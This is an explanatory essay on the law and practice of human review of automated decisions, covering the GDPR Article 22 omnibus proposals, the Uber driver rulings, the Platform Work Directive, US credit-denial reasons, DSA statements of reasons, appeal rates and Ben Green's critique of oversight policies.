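On 19 November 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a separate plan to simplify the GDPR. The plan's wording on Article 22 appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working document that marks member states' changes to the plan. The Commission wanted to clarify that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It also wanted to change what "necessary" means for a contract, so that a company would no longer be barred from leaving a decision entirely to software just because a person could make it.

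A bank can nearly always employ someone to read loan applications, so it currently struggles to argue that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's wording, it could have automated these decisions more confidently. Applicants would still have had a right to human intervention afterwards, but they would have had to ask for it.

Member states then backed away from the changes to Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had campaigned against the changes, wrote in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that they "appear to have been removed" from the Council's compromise. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* stated that the proposal to weaken the article was no longer present.

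Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's 179-page negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. SCL and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) both summarise its changes to the GDPR, including new rules on pseudonymised data, research and reports of data breaches. Neither lists a change to Article 22. This is consistent with the earlier removal still standing, but the summaries could have omitted an amendment, so they do not prove what the mandate contains on Article 22.

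The summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin describes a change that could affect people seeking explanations. A request for an explanation under Article 15 is legally an access request, and organisations can refuse access requests that are excessive. The Commission had wanted to restrict requests that people make "for purposes other than the protection of their data", which a company might have used against an applicant who wanted the information mainly to fight a refusal. In the mandate, a request could count as excessive if the organisation can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. An ordinary applicant preparing a challenge should be safe under that wording.

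None of this is law yet. The Council cannot start negotiations until the European Parliament adopts its own position. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament and no date for a vote. According to Lewis Silkin, EU leaders hope to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027. Until the law changes, the existing Article 22 applies, and the Commission's wording could return in the negotiations.

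### Drivers who asked why they lost their accounts

Workers have used the GDPR to learn how software directs them. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, giving them only general reasons. A driver accused of using "fraudulent software" can't rebut the accusation without knowing which trip or signal raised the suspicion.

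Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, so the decisions weren't solely automated. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' review was more than largely symbolic. For example, the company hadn't explained what qualifications the employees had. The appeal court ordered Uber to tell drivers about the logic of the decisions and the main factors behind them. It also found that some of the software's other activities, such as allocating rides, could affect drivers enough to trigger the same duty. It rejected Uber's broad claims of trade secrecy.

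Placing the burden of proof on the company probably helped the affected person most. A driver cannot find out how long an employee in another country spent on his file, but the company can produce records if it has them. Winning didn't guarantee a useful answer. In October 2023, a Dutch court found that Uber had not fully complied with the earlier ruling and held it liable for 584,000 euros in penalties.

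The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 makes some of this unnecessary for people who find work through apps. It covers decisions that software takes or supports, so companies can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. A person, not software, must decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person to discuss it with. If the worker asks for a review, the company must send a precise reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it within another two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

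The directive also bars companies from dismissing or disciplining reviewers for overriding the software. Case managers at naviHealth lacked this protection, if the reports about its targets are right. At least every two years, companies must evaluate how their systems affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government misses the deadline, a driver would have to keep relying on the GDPR and existing national law, because he generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

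### What mandated explanations become in practice

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, they must either give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell them of their right to request those reasons. The official commentary on the regulation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A model form has tick boxes for reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

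Under the commentary, a legally adequate reason can contain very little. A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or how much longer it should have been. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. These two baselines can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and the applicant will see only one set.

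In 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that complex algorithms don't excuse vague notices. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, a lender that ticked the box for insufficient income would probably break the law. The Bureau had good reason to clarify this, because a checklist written for loan officers in the 1970s has no box for most of the information a modern model can use.

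Even short notices can help when they lead people to their own data. An applicant refused because of a credit report can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their reports with a researcher's help. About 26 per cent found at least one potentially important error. After disputes, 21 per cent had a report changed, and 13 per cent had a credit score change. For about 5 per cent, the score rose enough to put them in a lower risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. People who check alone would probably find fewer errors. Applicants can also dispute only the data, not the weight a model gives it.

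The EU's Digital Services Act requires much fuller reasons when an online platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account. Under Article 17, the platform must tell the user what it did, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or platform rule it believes the user broke and why, and how to appeal. Platforms must also send these reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Articles 27 and 38 set different rules for the ranking of feeds.

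Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied the first 100 days of this database in 2023, during which eight large social media platforms submitted 353 million statements, or about 3.5 million a day. Nobody writes that many explanations by hand, so most of them must be templates. They found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's intended structure and that a remarkable share of the entries was inconsistent, especially those from X.

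Researchers can still use the database to compare how platforms moderate content and to notice implausible claims, which no single user could do. But they can't judge whether a platform was right in an individual case, because an entry records the category of the alleged violation without the post itself. The entry also doesn't record whether the user appealed and won.

### How many people appeal and win

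KFF, a health policy research organisation, publishes better figures on appeals for two kinds of American health insurance, where patients also receive a written reason for a refusal and instructions for contesting it. Many of these refusals did not involve AI, but the figures show how people use a right to have a decision reviewed. The table converts KFF's percentages for 2023 into numbers per 1,000 refusals.

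| Refusals in 2023 | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval before treatment | 117 | 96 | 904 |
| Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, claims for payment | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 5 | More than 995 |

Appeals help those who make them. In Medicare Advantage, more than four in five succeeded, but they changed fewer than one refusal in ten. Not all the remaining refusals were mistakes, and doctors sometimes solve a problem by sending a corrected request instead of appealing. Still, the inspector general's figures on naviHealth also show that appeals were rare but often succeeded.

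Review at the affected person's request has an advantage over routine review, because a larger share of the cases it brings to the reviewer are errors. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loan applicants and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do one in ten of the others. The loan officer then receives 50 wrong refusals and 90 right ones, so 36 per cent of the cases she reviews are errors, compared with 10 per cent of all refusals.

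This makes it far easier for her to do more good than harm. If she mistakenly overturns 5 per cent of the correct refusals she sees, she would have to catch 45 per cent of the wrong ones to fix as many decisions as she spoils when reviewing everyone, but only 9 per cent when reviewing appeals. She is also less likely to lose concentration when one in three cases contains an error. An applicant who writes "I never missed that payment, here is the bank statement" also gives her information the software never had.

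Her review cannot help the 50 wrongly refused applicants who didn't appeal. They may have been ill, short of time, or convinced by a confidently worded letter that the refusal was fair. A bank that reviews only appeals leaves these people to find its errors themselves.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people are wrong to assume a human will treat them better than a machine, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might often serve them better. The experiments on review partly support this, since people who second-guess a more accurate machine tend to make its answers worse. But a right to good calibration is hard for one person to enforce. A model can be well calibrated across thousands of borrowers and still use the wrong payment history for one of them.

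### Green's case against policies that rely on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that some went beyond limiting automation and preserving discretion, and required "meaningful" human involvement. His first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, which agrees with much of the evidence on automation bias and overrides.

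Green's second objection is that oversight policies legitimise faulty tools. A government that wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can promise that an official will always have the final say, which makes the tool seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the official becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

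Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin court had violated his rights by considering his COMPAS risk score at sentencing, because the company behind the score kept its method secret and he couldn't challenge it. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, ruling that judges may consider such scores as long as the score doesn't determine the sentence and the judges receive written warnings about its limits. The court relied partly on the judge's discretion to justify the use of a score that the defendant couldn't examine, but it required no evidence that judges can use their discretion to correct such scores.

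Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification. The hospital, for example, would have to show beforehand that its nurses catch dangerous discharge dates under normal time pressure, not just that they can override them.

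Some scholars accept Green's evidence but object to treating all oversight as error correction. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles a person may play, including correcting mistakes, giving reasons, slowing a process down and treating the affected person with dignity. A benefits official who can't outperform the software may still be able to listen to a claimant and explain the decision. They advise lawmakers to specify the person's role and provide the means to perform it. However, a claimant who has lost her income may reasonably care more about whether the decision is correct than whether the official is sympathetic.

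Johann Laux builds on Green's proposal in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an analysis of the AI Act. Laux argues that lawmakers should assume overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, as democracies do with others who hold power. Laux's remedies include limited terms, decisions by more than one person and a second group to check the overseers.

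The call workers in Allegheny County are the best counterexample to Green's first objection. But their success also supports the demand for evidence, because nobody could have predicted it from a written policy letting staff override the score.

Institutional oversight would also be slow, and public reviewers could approve a bad system, especially one that harms an unpopular minority. Approval in advance would not help someone whose file contains a wrong number. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a public review might have stopped the tax office from using nationality in its risk model before any family lost money. But a parent whose form lacked a signature would still have needed a letter identifying the missing signature and an official with the power to accept it late.
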